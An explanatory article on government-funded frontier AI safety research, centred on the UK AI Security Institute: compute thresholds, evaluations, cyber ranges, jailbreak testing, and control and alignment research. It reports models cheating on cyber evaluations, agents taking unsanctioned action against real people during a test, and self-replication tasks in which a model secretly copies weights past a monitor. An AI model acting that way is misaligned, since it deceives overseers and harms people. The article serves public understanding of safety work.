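# Government-funded safety research on frontier AI models: what it covers, who does it and how it is paid for

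## What frontier models are, and how their safety became a government research programme

Government-funded safety research on frontier AI models covers the harms that the most capable AI models could cause and ways to prevent them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. In 2023 the usual examples were the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. That year, governments began to treat the safety of such models as a separate research programme, with its own institutes, agendas and budgets. Until then, most testing of leading models had taken place inside the companies that built them. The fullest example of a government programme is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government that tests leading models before and after release, studies how they could do harm, and pays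 outside researchers to work on remedies.

Developers build a frontier model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Each wrong guess leads to small adjustments in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, carefully chosen dataset so that it answers questions usefully and declines some requests. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper of October 2023, noted that pre-training took the vast majority of the computing work, and that a model's average performance improved fairly predictably as developers added computing power and data. But nobody could reliably predict which new abilities a larger model would have, and users sometimes found abilities that the developer had missed. Much of the case for safety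 research starts from this difficulty in knowing what a model can do.

### Danger or rank

Three definitions of a frontier model appeared within four months in 2023, and they do not pick out the same models.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The group included people from universities, think tanks and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert to make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition includes models that might turn out to be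 dangerous because many of the proposed precautions have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is. The group judged that the models already in use in July 2023 did not appear to have capabilities that severe, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might qualify as frontier models.

Later the same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined frontier models as large-scale models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition does not mention danger. Taken literally, it covers only a model that is better than every existing one, so a new model would stop qualifying once it was itself the most advanced existing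 model. That is unlikely to have been the intention for a membership rule. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now uses a looser definition, which includes any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore be most of a year behind the leader and still qualify. The Forum widened the definition to bring in more organisations that could contribute.

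The UK government wrote its own definition for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its discussion paper covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. This definition also ranks models against each other, but the word "match" allows the most advanced existing models to qualify. It left out powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. At the time of the summit, however, the government included narrow systems with a high potential for harm in the scope of its new institute, and it described "frontier AI" as a contested term.

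Some model is always the best, so a definition of "frontier" by rank always covers at least one model, while a definition by danger may cover none, as perhaps in mid-2023, or a great many. If this year's leading models cross a dangerous level of skill in biology, they will be just as useful to someone planning a poisoning in two years, when newer models have overtaken them and they no longer count as frontier by rank. Anderljung and colleagues expected that regulators would in time be able to identify training runs likely to produce dangerous capabilities even if the resulting models were not state of the art. They also noted that a capability can become less dangerous as society's defences improve.

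Danger is a hard criterion to apply because someone has to estimate how likely a model is to have dangerous capabilities before deciding whether the rules about them apply. Some of the paper's authors preferred rank for this reason, and suggested that one way to apply it was to look for models trained with more computing power than any model already deployed. Lawmakers have since taken a similar approach, but with fixed thresholds for computing power.

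### Lines drawn in training compute

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a compute threshold is a legal cutoff set at a particular number of operations. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations as a possible threshold. Laws in the European Union and California now include such thresholds, and California's is ten times as high as the EU's.

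The European Union's AI Act has a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the class consists of the most advanced models at a given time and any others of equivalent impact. The Act uses training compute as a proxy, so a model is presumed to belong to the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (calculations on numbers in the form computers use for fractions). The Commission can also add a model by its own decision. The threshold is still 10^25 in the text in force on 27 July 2026, which includes the changes made by the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus (European Commission, *Article 51*).

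Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate where it stands with a rule of thumb:

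training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter enters into about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, which adds four operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

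6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Llama's training compute was therefore nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well under half the Californian threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would have passed the European threshold after about 4 trillion training tokens and reached the Californian one after about 41 trillion.

The rule also matches a worked example from the Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 operations. A developer can instead calculate the total from hardware use. In another of the examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, which implies that each chip performed almost 5 × 10^14 operations a second.

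Anderljung and colleagues had worried that a developer could release a model below the training compute threshold and somebody else could then train it further, bringing the combined total above the threshold. California partly closes this loophole by counting later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes along with the original run. In Europe, under the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies a systemic-risk model heavily enough to become its legal provider takes on the provider's duties for the modified model. According to the guidelines, the AI Act also exempts freely licensed open-source models from several documentation duties, but not if they are models with systemic risk.

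Training compute is a rough measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable every year. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations, so the models just below a fixed threshold keep improving. The UK government's discussion paper cited research suggesting that better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. If that pace held, a level of capability that took 10^26 operations in mid-2023 would have taken about an eighth as many in mid-2026, or 1.25 × 10^25, just over the European threshold and far below the Californian one. Improvements after pre-training make compute an even less reliable measure. Better prompts, tools such as web browsers, "scaffolds" (software that lets a model plan and carry out a long task step by step) and small sets of good fine-tuning data can each raise a model's abilities with a tiny fraction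 of the compute used in pre-training.

Some dangerous systems are not large general-purpose models. Anderljung and colleagues described an experiment in which researchers used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. *California SB 53* (2025), which set the Californian line, also includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation.

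A compute threshold can be applied before a model is trained, because developers plan very large training runs carefully, for financial as well as technical reasons, and know roughly how much compute they will use. The recitals of the AI Act rely on the same reasoning, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, in saying that a provider should know in advance that it will cross the threshold. Tests for dangerous capabilities can't give this advance notice because they require an existing model. A compute threshold is also objective, and it tends to exempt those who could least afford to comply. At 2023 prices, 10^26 operations would have cost close to $100 million or more in computing alone, so university laboratories would fall well below a threshold set at that level.

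Compute thresholds can be adjusted as the technology advances. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by formula as algorithms improve, much as some dollar amounts in American law are adjusted using the consumer price index. In the EU, the Commission has the power and the duty to amend the threshold when the state of the art requires it. In a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, EU lawmakers described compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

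The objection and the reply are both sound because they concern different uses of the number. A compute threshold is a workable way to decide in advance which developers must report and take precautions, but it is a poor way to tell whether a finished model is dangerous, which requires examining the model itself.

### From taskforce to institute

The British body that now does such examinations began as a taskforce for building and adopting AI. On 24 April 2023 ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the one that handled Covid vaccines. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* is mostly about growth and competitiveness. The Taskforce was to give the country its own "sovereign" capability in foundation models and spread their use. It would spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services,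 with the first pilots due within six months. Safety and reliability were included largely as the condition for public trust.

Within two months, safety research had become a key focus of the Taskforce's work before the summit. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a UK government press release of 18 June, named Hogarth as chair. He was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. AI companies had also promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes, and that promise became the basis for nearly all the institute's later testing.

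By the autumn the group had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November 2023 the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out the terms. The institute took over the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations, which had been the supporting part of the April plan. Policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept the rest of the original mission, which was to find new public-sector uses for AI and strengthen national capability.

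The institute's three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out and encourage basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Ministers did not make it a regulator or give it responsibility for decisions to release a model, and its evaluations do not aim to certify any system as "safe". According to its founding document, evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to confirm that its safeguards work. This was one of the reasons the document gave for funding basic research as well.

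The institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, the UK government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services will move there too, so AISI will still share a department with the officials responsible for increasing the use of AI.

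### What the research covers

Most of the research concerns two kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person uses a model to do harm, for instance to break into a hospital's computers. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The two need different remedies because a misused model may be doing exactly what its user asked.

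An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Our Research Agenda*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one that tests whether models comply with requests for technical help with crimes. AISI staff and colleagues elsewhere in government wrote the requests, some openly harmful and others with possible innocent uses, then reworded and repeated them to build a large set. They gave these to a variety of models and had another language model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high share of substantial help suggests that the developer's refusal training is weak. AISI acknowledges that the test used only text, allowed one request at a time, and measured whether a model complied, not how much a criminal would gain.

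Evaluators study loss of control by breaking a worrying ability into smaller skills and testing those. AISI, for example, identified the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet and built 50 tasks to cover them. In one task, the model has to secretly copy a model's weights (its trained parameters) to an outside location while completing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing. A low score on such tests may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly, so part of AISI's work is elicitation, which means getting full performance out of a model with better prompts, tools and extra training. For cyberattacks, AISI also has human specialists work with the model, because automatic tests tend to miss what a skilled attacker could get from it.

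Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as refusal training and filters that check its inputs and outputs. AISI tests safeguards by trying to get round them, and a method that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Using AgentHarm, a test it published in 2025, AISI found that leading models were surprisingly likely to carry out malicious tasks even without a jailbreak. Open-weight models are harder to protect because anyone who has the parameters can use further training to remove the refusals.

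Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. The AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes it from control, which means trying to keep a system within bounds even if alignment has failed. *Our priority research areas*, an AISI call for outside projects, frames control as the question of how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, and alignment as the question of how to design systems that do not attempt them.

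Control research uses methods from ordinary computer security. One model monitors another, the system gets access only to what it needs, and a "red team" plays the untrustworthy AI and tries to get past the defences. Researchers may then present the results as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AISI has sketched how a company might argue that an AI agent working inside it would not leak sensitive data. The argument holds only if the red team has drawn out the model's full ability to steal data, the defences work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer has been cautious in predicting real behaviour from test results.

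Alignment research at AISI is more theoretical. It has concentrated on honesty, because a deceptive system could hide its other faults. One line of work looks for proofs, which AISI calls asymptotic guarantees, that if a training process has fully converged, some claim about the resulting system must hold. Experiments then have to show that real training comes close enough to convergence for the proof to apply. AISI does not claim to be near its goal, and states in its agenda that no reliable methods are known for preventing sufficiently capable systems from getting round safeguards and causing harm.

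The agenda, which AISI published on 6 May 2025, groups the work like this:

- Risks in particular domains: cyber misuse; dual-use science (scientific skill with both beneficial and harmful applications, on which AISI withholds the details); criminal misuse; autonomous systems, which is where loss of control belongs; societal resilience, meaning how well institutions cope as AI spreads through them; and human influence, which covers manipulation, deception and emotional dependence.
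- Measurement in general: the science of evaluations, and elicitation under the heading "capabilities post-training".
- Remedies: safeguards, control and alignment.

A shorter list in the AI Security Institute's *About*, still current in June 2026, covers much the same areas, with a question for each. It omits criminal misuse and dual-use science, but AISI offers it only as a set of examples. Its question on autonomy is how well AI systems can do AI research, copy themselves and evade control. The change since the 2023 founding document is clearer, because that document's priorities for evaluation included privacy, biased outputs and discrimination, and none of these has a heading in the 2025 agenda.

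The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities issued by an international group of AI researchers in May 2025, divides the field into three parts: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Most of AISI's domains and both of its measurement programmes would fall under assessment, and its alignment work under development. The Consensus uses "control" more broadly than AISI does, to include every kind of monitoring and intervention once a system is in use. That covers much of what AISI classes as safeguards, whereas AISI's control team works on the particular case of a model that may be trying to evade its restrictions. The two schemes cover similar research, but the Consensus organises it by stage in a system's life, while AISI starts from the kinds of harm a government worries about.

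### Where opinion divides

Most people involved see some value in all of these topics, but they disagree about which should come first and who should do the work. There are five main views. The first is that governments should test the strongest models themselves, because governments have access to secret knowledge about weapons and have no product to sell. The second is that public money should go into making models safe. Its supporters can point to *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, in which the AI Security Institute (AISI) states that this gap "is growing fast". The third is that the work should serve national security and technical standards. The United States moved in this direction in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The fourth is that countries should share the work, since the models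 cross borders and few states could afford a full programme alone. The fifth comes from critics of the focus on frontier models, who argue that it leaves out too many of the harms AI already causes.

Much of the disagreement is about whether testing can show that a model is safe. If it can, a strong testing institute is most of what a government needs, but if it can only find faults, the case for spending on alignment and control is much stronger. Legal powers are also disputed. AISI was set up to depend on companies' consent for access to their models before release, and people disagree about how long such an arrangement can last once its findings start to cost the companies money. They also disagree about how much governments should spend, and whether taxpayers or the companies that build the models should pay.

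## The view that governments should test the strongest models themselves

A company that has spent heavily on a new model also chooses how to test it for dangers, which results to publish and whether to release it. Supporters of government testing want someone with no product to sell to examine the model too. The UK government set out their case when it founded AISI in November 2023. Developers did their own safety research, but there was "no common standard in quality or consistency", so two companies could both describe a model as low-risk without having measured the same thing. Governments and other outsiders also could not verify the results of companies' tests on their own models.

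The government argued that only a state can test for threats to national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge that even a careful company lacks. For example, to judge whether an answer would help somebody build a weapon, a tester has to know where weapon-makers tend to get stuck, and states keep that secret.

Ministers also needed the results themselves. They argued that they could not make good policy on AI until they understood it better than they did in 2023. A government that relies on a company's launch announcement learns about new capabilities when everyone else does, and only about those the company chose to measure. If it has its own testers, it may find out early enough to warn hospitals or power companies. AISI's stated mission was therefore to "minimise surprise", and ministers described its evaluations as an early warning system. They also hoped AISI could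 pass information between developers, since competition law and trade secrets limit what rival firms can tell each other directly.

### A test from start to finish

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 models, some before release and some after. The tests differ a good deal, but most involve the same steps.

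The developer first voluntarily agrees to give AISI access to a near-final version of the model, which may have different safeguards from the public one. Testers often want the safeguards off, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. Access is often incomplete in other ways. For example, AISI frequently cannot fine-tune a model, so it cannot test what the model could do with extra training.

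Governments can have little time to test a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI published its own safety document for the model on 17 November, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI ran its hardest test twelve times, and half of the runs took more than 15 hours, so it must have run several at once.

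The testers then choose a risk and turn it into a question they can test. They may take the question from the developer's rules. For example, one criterion for "Critical", OpenAI's top rating for hacking ability, is whether a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. Testers can get a fairly clear answer to that question, but not to the question of whether the model is dangerous.

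Specialists build the tasks, usually long before the model arrives. They grade each cyber task by the experience a person would need to complete it: technically minded novice, apprentice (one to three years in the job), practitioner (three to ten years) or expert (more than ten years). They also estimate how long an expert would take. AISI keeps many of its tasks private, which makes models less likely to have been trained on the answers.

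Testers also have to prevent the model from acting outside the test. The AI Security Institute disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It has since made its test environments more secure. A private laboratory could have had the same accident, but it is awkward for a body meant to protect the public.

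Test results also depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, and extra effort on it can change them a good deal. In its Trends Report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an experiment in which staff spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and supporting software around a leading model. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, with no change to the model itself. AISI's best setup also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to solve a quarter of the tasks. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit on computing effort changed how difficult a task agents could solve and how fast the frontier appeared to move. A tester who economises on elicitation will make models look less capable, and therefore safer, than they are. This is a good argument for having at least one well-funded tester.

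For most of its tests AISI gives the model ten attempts at each task. Three successes make a success rate of 0.3 for that task, and the model's score is the average across all the tasks. AISI reports a standard error with it, which indicates how far chance might have moved the score:

standard error = standard deviation of the task success rates ÷ √(number of tasks)

With 70 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is about 0.05, or five percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models may be chance. Where possible, AISI compares the score with that of human experts on the same questions. Other language models do much of the marking, and AISI has developed statistical methods to check their reliability. Staff also need to see how a model reached its answer, because a success rate that includes cheating overstates the model's skill. In July 2026 AISI reported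 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The findings go to the developer and to other parts of government. The developer decides what to do about them.

### What different tests can show

The quickest kind of test is a set of questions. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, on tasks such as planning experiments and interpreting data, and gave them to people with doctorates or equivalent experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts' score at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best exceeded it by up to 60% in relative terms, which means a score of about 61%. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, the biology experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better, a score of a little above 80%.

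A question set is easy to repeat with every new model, so it is good for following a trend, but it is weaker evidence of danger. The questions cover much of the field, while a biologist with a doctorate knows only one part of it well, so some of the models' lead probably comes from breadth. A person can also know the right answer and still fail at the laboratory work. AISI came slightly closer to testing practical skill with questions based on the kind of photographs a novice might take in a laboratory. Models did far worse than experts on these questions until mid-2025, when some models overtook the experts.

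Testers give long tasks to agents, which are models with tools that can take many steps on their own. Of AISI's software tasks that would take a human expert an hour or more, the best agents completed fewer than 5% in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025. In biology, agents learned to find the data they needed for a computer-based design task without being told where to look, but they still had trouble completing the design.

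AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take an expert. This rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026, and the strongest models of that spring beat even the revised trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The revision matters to anyone planning defences because task length grows nearly sixfold in a year at the new rate, compared with nearly threefold at the old one.

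Long tasks test whether a model can use its knowledge, though usually in a simplified setting. On 11 of the AI Security Institute's tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing a copy and keeping it running. The institute judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions at that time.

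The main question in misuse is how much a model adds to a person's abilities, which neither design measures. AISI studies this by comparing people who have a model's help with people who have only the internet. In one such study, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions) for work with viruses. Graders scored the protocols from 1 to 10, and any protocol below 5 lacked at least one essential component. People who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI tested some AI-written protocols in a real laboratory to validate the scores.

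An odds ratio is easy to misread because the increase it implies depends on the comparison group's success rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 54% of the group with models did. If only 5% had, it would mean about 20%. Either would be a serious increase, and the confidence interval makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the study measured written plans, and a novice with a good plan may still lack the practical skill to carry it out. AISI's internal studies partly address this gap. They found that novices with access to a model were able to succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more did better. The second finding is harder to interpret, because people who asked more questions may also have been more diligent.

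Comparisons between groups of people give the most direct evidence about misuse, but they are slow, and a new model can appear before the last study's results are in. They also measure what novices do with a model, so testing what a model can do without human help requires a different kind of environment. AISI has built several of these to test hacking.

### Simulated networks and the cyber results of 2026

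A cyber range is a network of computers that imitates a possible target. A model tested on one has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in the right order and recover when one fails, so a range tests persistence as well as skill. The Trends Report of December 2025 gave results for the first three of nine stages in one range. Models increasingly completed the easiest stage but had low success rates on the other two.

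In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of these networks. The network, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts. On expert-level individual tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, too close to rank them with confidence, but both were far ahead of GPT-5.4's 52.4%.

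These results were limited as evidence about real companies because AISI had planted a route through The Last Ones, and the network was small and poorly defended. So AISI spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether models could find and exploit a route through a network where nobody had planted one.

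The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with a twelfth lost to an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although the institute thinks more time or different prompts might have changed that. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

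The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. The network had automatic defences but no security staff to monitor it and respond. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network, so the test is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. AISI plans to test the two separately. Other conditions made the task harder, or at least different. The models had no internet access, and the network was small, with no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in.

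Irregular, a private company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, since the targets differed and AISI's error gave the models it tested a head start. But a minister with only these two documents would struggle to say how well a defended company would withstand an attack. The lack of a common standard, which the government complained of in 2023, now affects outside testers as well.

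RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators add active defenders, partly because models are close to exhausting the simpler tests. AISI has had the same problem with its ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of one of them, Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI's mission is to minimise surprise, and in this case the surprise came from its own test rather than from an attack.

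The result prompted the National Cyber Security Centre to warn organisations, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in frontier AI changes the calculation of risk for all of them. This is close to what AISI's founders intended, which was for a government tester to pass its findings to an agency that people already listen to. However, the public warning came about two weeks after OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

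### How long before anyone can download it

Open-weight models tend to reach the same level as closed models later, so a warning about a closed model also applies to them. Because nobody can withdraw a model's weights once a developer has published them, defenders have only until open-weight models catch up to prepare.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI matched each open-weight model to the earlier closed model with the most similar performance. On 70 individual cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of February 2026. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven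 months older. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has far fewer ranges than individual tasks.

The lower prices of open-weight models narrow the gap further for an attacker who wants to make many attempts. A long run on a range cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, although it also got less far. Safeguards hardly slowed AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, so they asked again.

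If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between March and June 2027. This estimate is rough because it rests on two open-weight models, and AISI did not try especially hard to get the best performance out of them. AISI also cautions that these models' progress does not predict whether later open-weight models will match the leaps closed models made from April 2026 onwards.

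### Inspect

AISI runs its evaluations on Inspect, software that it wrote and has made freely available since April 2024. A test in Inspect consists of a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets how the model works on them, such as which prompts and tools it uses, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Because the parts are separate, a researcher can give the same tasks to a different model, or keep the model and change the tools, and see what difference it makes. This makes it easier to agree on a common standard, though it does not create one.

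The AI Security Institute has steadily added to Inspect. In November 2024 it released dozens of ready-made evaluations, and in 2025 a toolkit for running agents in sealed environments. Later additions help researchers read the transcripts of long runs and stop a test once the estimate is stable enough. Anyone can use Inspect. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by models, have adopted it for their own evaluations.

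### What developers change, and who can check

Testing is of little use if developers ignore the results. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that AISI already helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. The clearest cases concern safeguards, where a tester can give the developer a working jailbreak to block. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits new training techniques for that model's greater resistance to jailbreaks. It also describes a programme in which internal and external testers look for jailbreaks and the company fixes what they find, then checks that the model resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds. It is hard to tell from the overview how much any one tester contributed.

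The effect of capability tests is less certain. After AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI launched it with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access, according to a company statement to *The Guardian* reported by Thesis9. The timing is consistent with AISI's result having influenced these measures, but OpenAI had also rated the model "Critical" itself, which would have been reason enough to take precautions.

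Outsiders can check only part of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) testing. Until December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report does not name the models or companies behind its results, and AISI withholds the methods of its high-risk tests to avoid aiding misuse. In 2023 the government objected that nobody could verify the companies' own evaluations, and a member of the public could now make much the same objection to AISI's.

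AISI has answered some of this by publishing more. In its 2026 cyber reports, it names the models, gives the number of runs and admits its mistakes, and other researchers can use its software to build comparable tests. Private evaluators such as Irregular provide a rough cross-check. But none of this covers the secret work, and the claim that only governments can do the testing has to be judged on that work. AISI's published biology baselines came from people with doctorates, and a commercial firm helped to build Zero Energy, so whatever classified knowledge adds must be mostly in tests that AISI does not describe. Another government can examine some of those tests. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before either model's release.

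## The view that public money should go into making models safe

AISI's tests on the simulated network Zero Energy showed what GPT-6.2 Astra could do to a small company's defences, but they did not improve any company's defences or make the next model less likely to attack. People who want public money to go into remedies argue that a government that only measures danger will describe the problem more and more exactly without doing anything to solve it.

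The AI Security Institute (AISI) accepted much of this argument in March 2025. After a year spent building evaluations, it announced that it would expand its own research on remedies and pay others to do more, because these were falling behind capabilities. It said that safeguards against misuse work best while the developer hosts the model and can monitor requests, vet users and fix weaknesses quickly. Most of that becomes impossible once the weights are public. Developers also design safeguards to stop human attackers, so they may fail against a model that is trying to subvert them. Control methods are meant for that case, but the institute expects them to become unreliable once models are so capable that human auditors cannot keep up. That would leave only alignment, which is not yet reliable either.

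The case for public money is partly the usual one for basic research. Companies could pay for safety research themselves, and they profit from alignment work that makes this year's product behave well. They have less reason to pay for a theorem that may matter in five years and that their rivals could use for free. In May 2025 UK AISI's Alignment Team added that coordination is also a problem, because which alignment research is most useful depends on what everyone else is doing. Few researchers can see the whole field, so they tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to experiment on. Other problems get little attention even when everything else depends on them. A public body with no product to finish can map the field and pay people to work on the neglected problems.

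### From a missing step to a grant

The team maps the field by writing safety cases for systems that do not yet exist. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases began in British nuclear regulation in 1965, and aviation, carmaking and other industries later adopted them. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* explains why AI might need them too. As long as a model lacks the abilities needed for, say, an irreversible loss of control, its developer can use capability tests to argue that it is safe. Once the model has those abilities, the developer needs another argument.

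A safety case sketch argues that a system is safe in a particular use, as if the research behind the argument were finished. The writer breaks that claim into smaller ones until each is small enough for a proof, an experiment or a survey to support it. The writer also lists "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. Some claims turn out to have no evidence, and the research programme is to fill those gaps.

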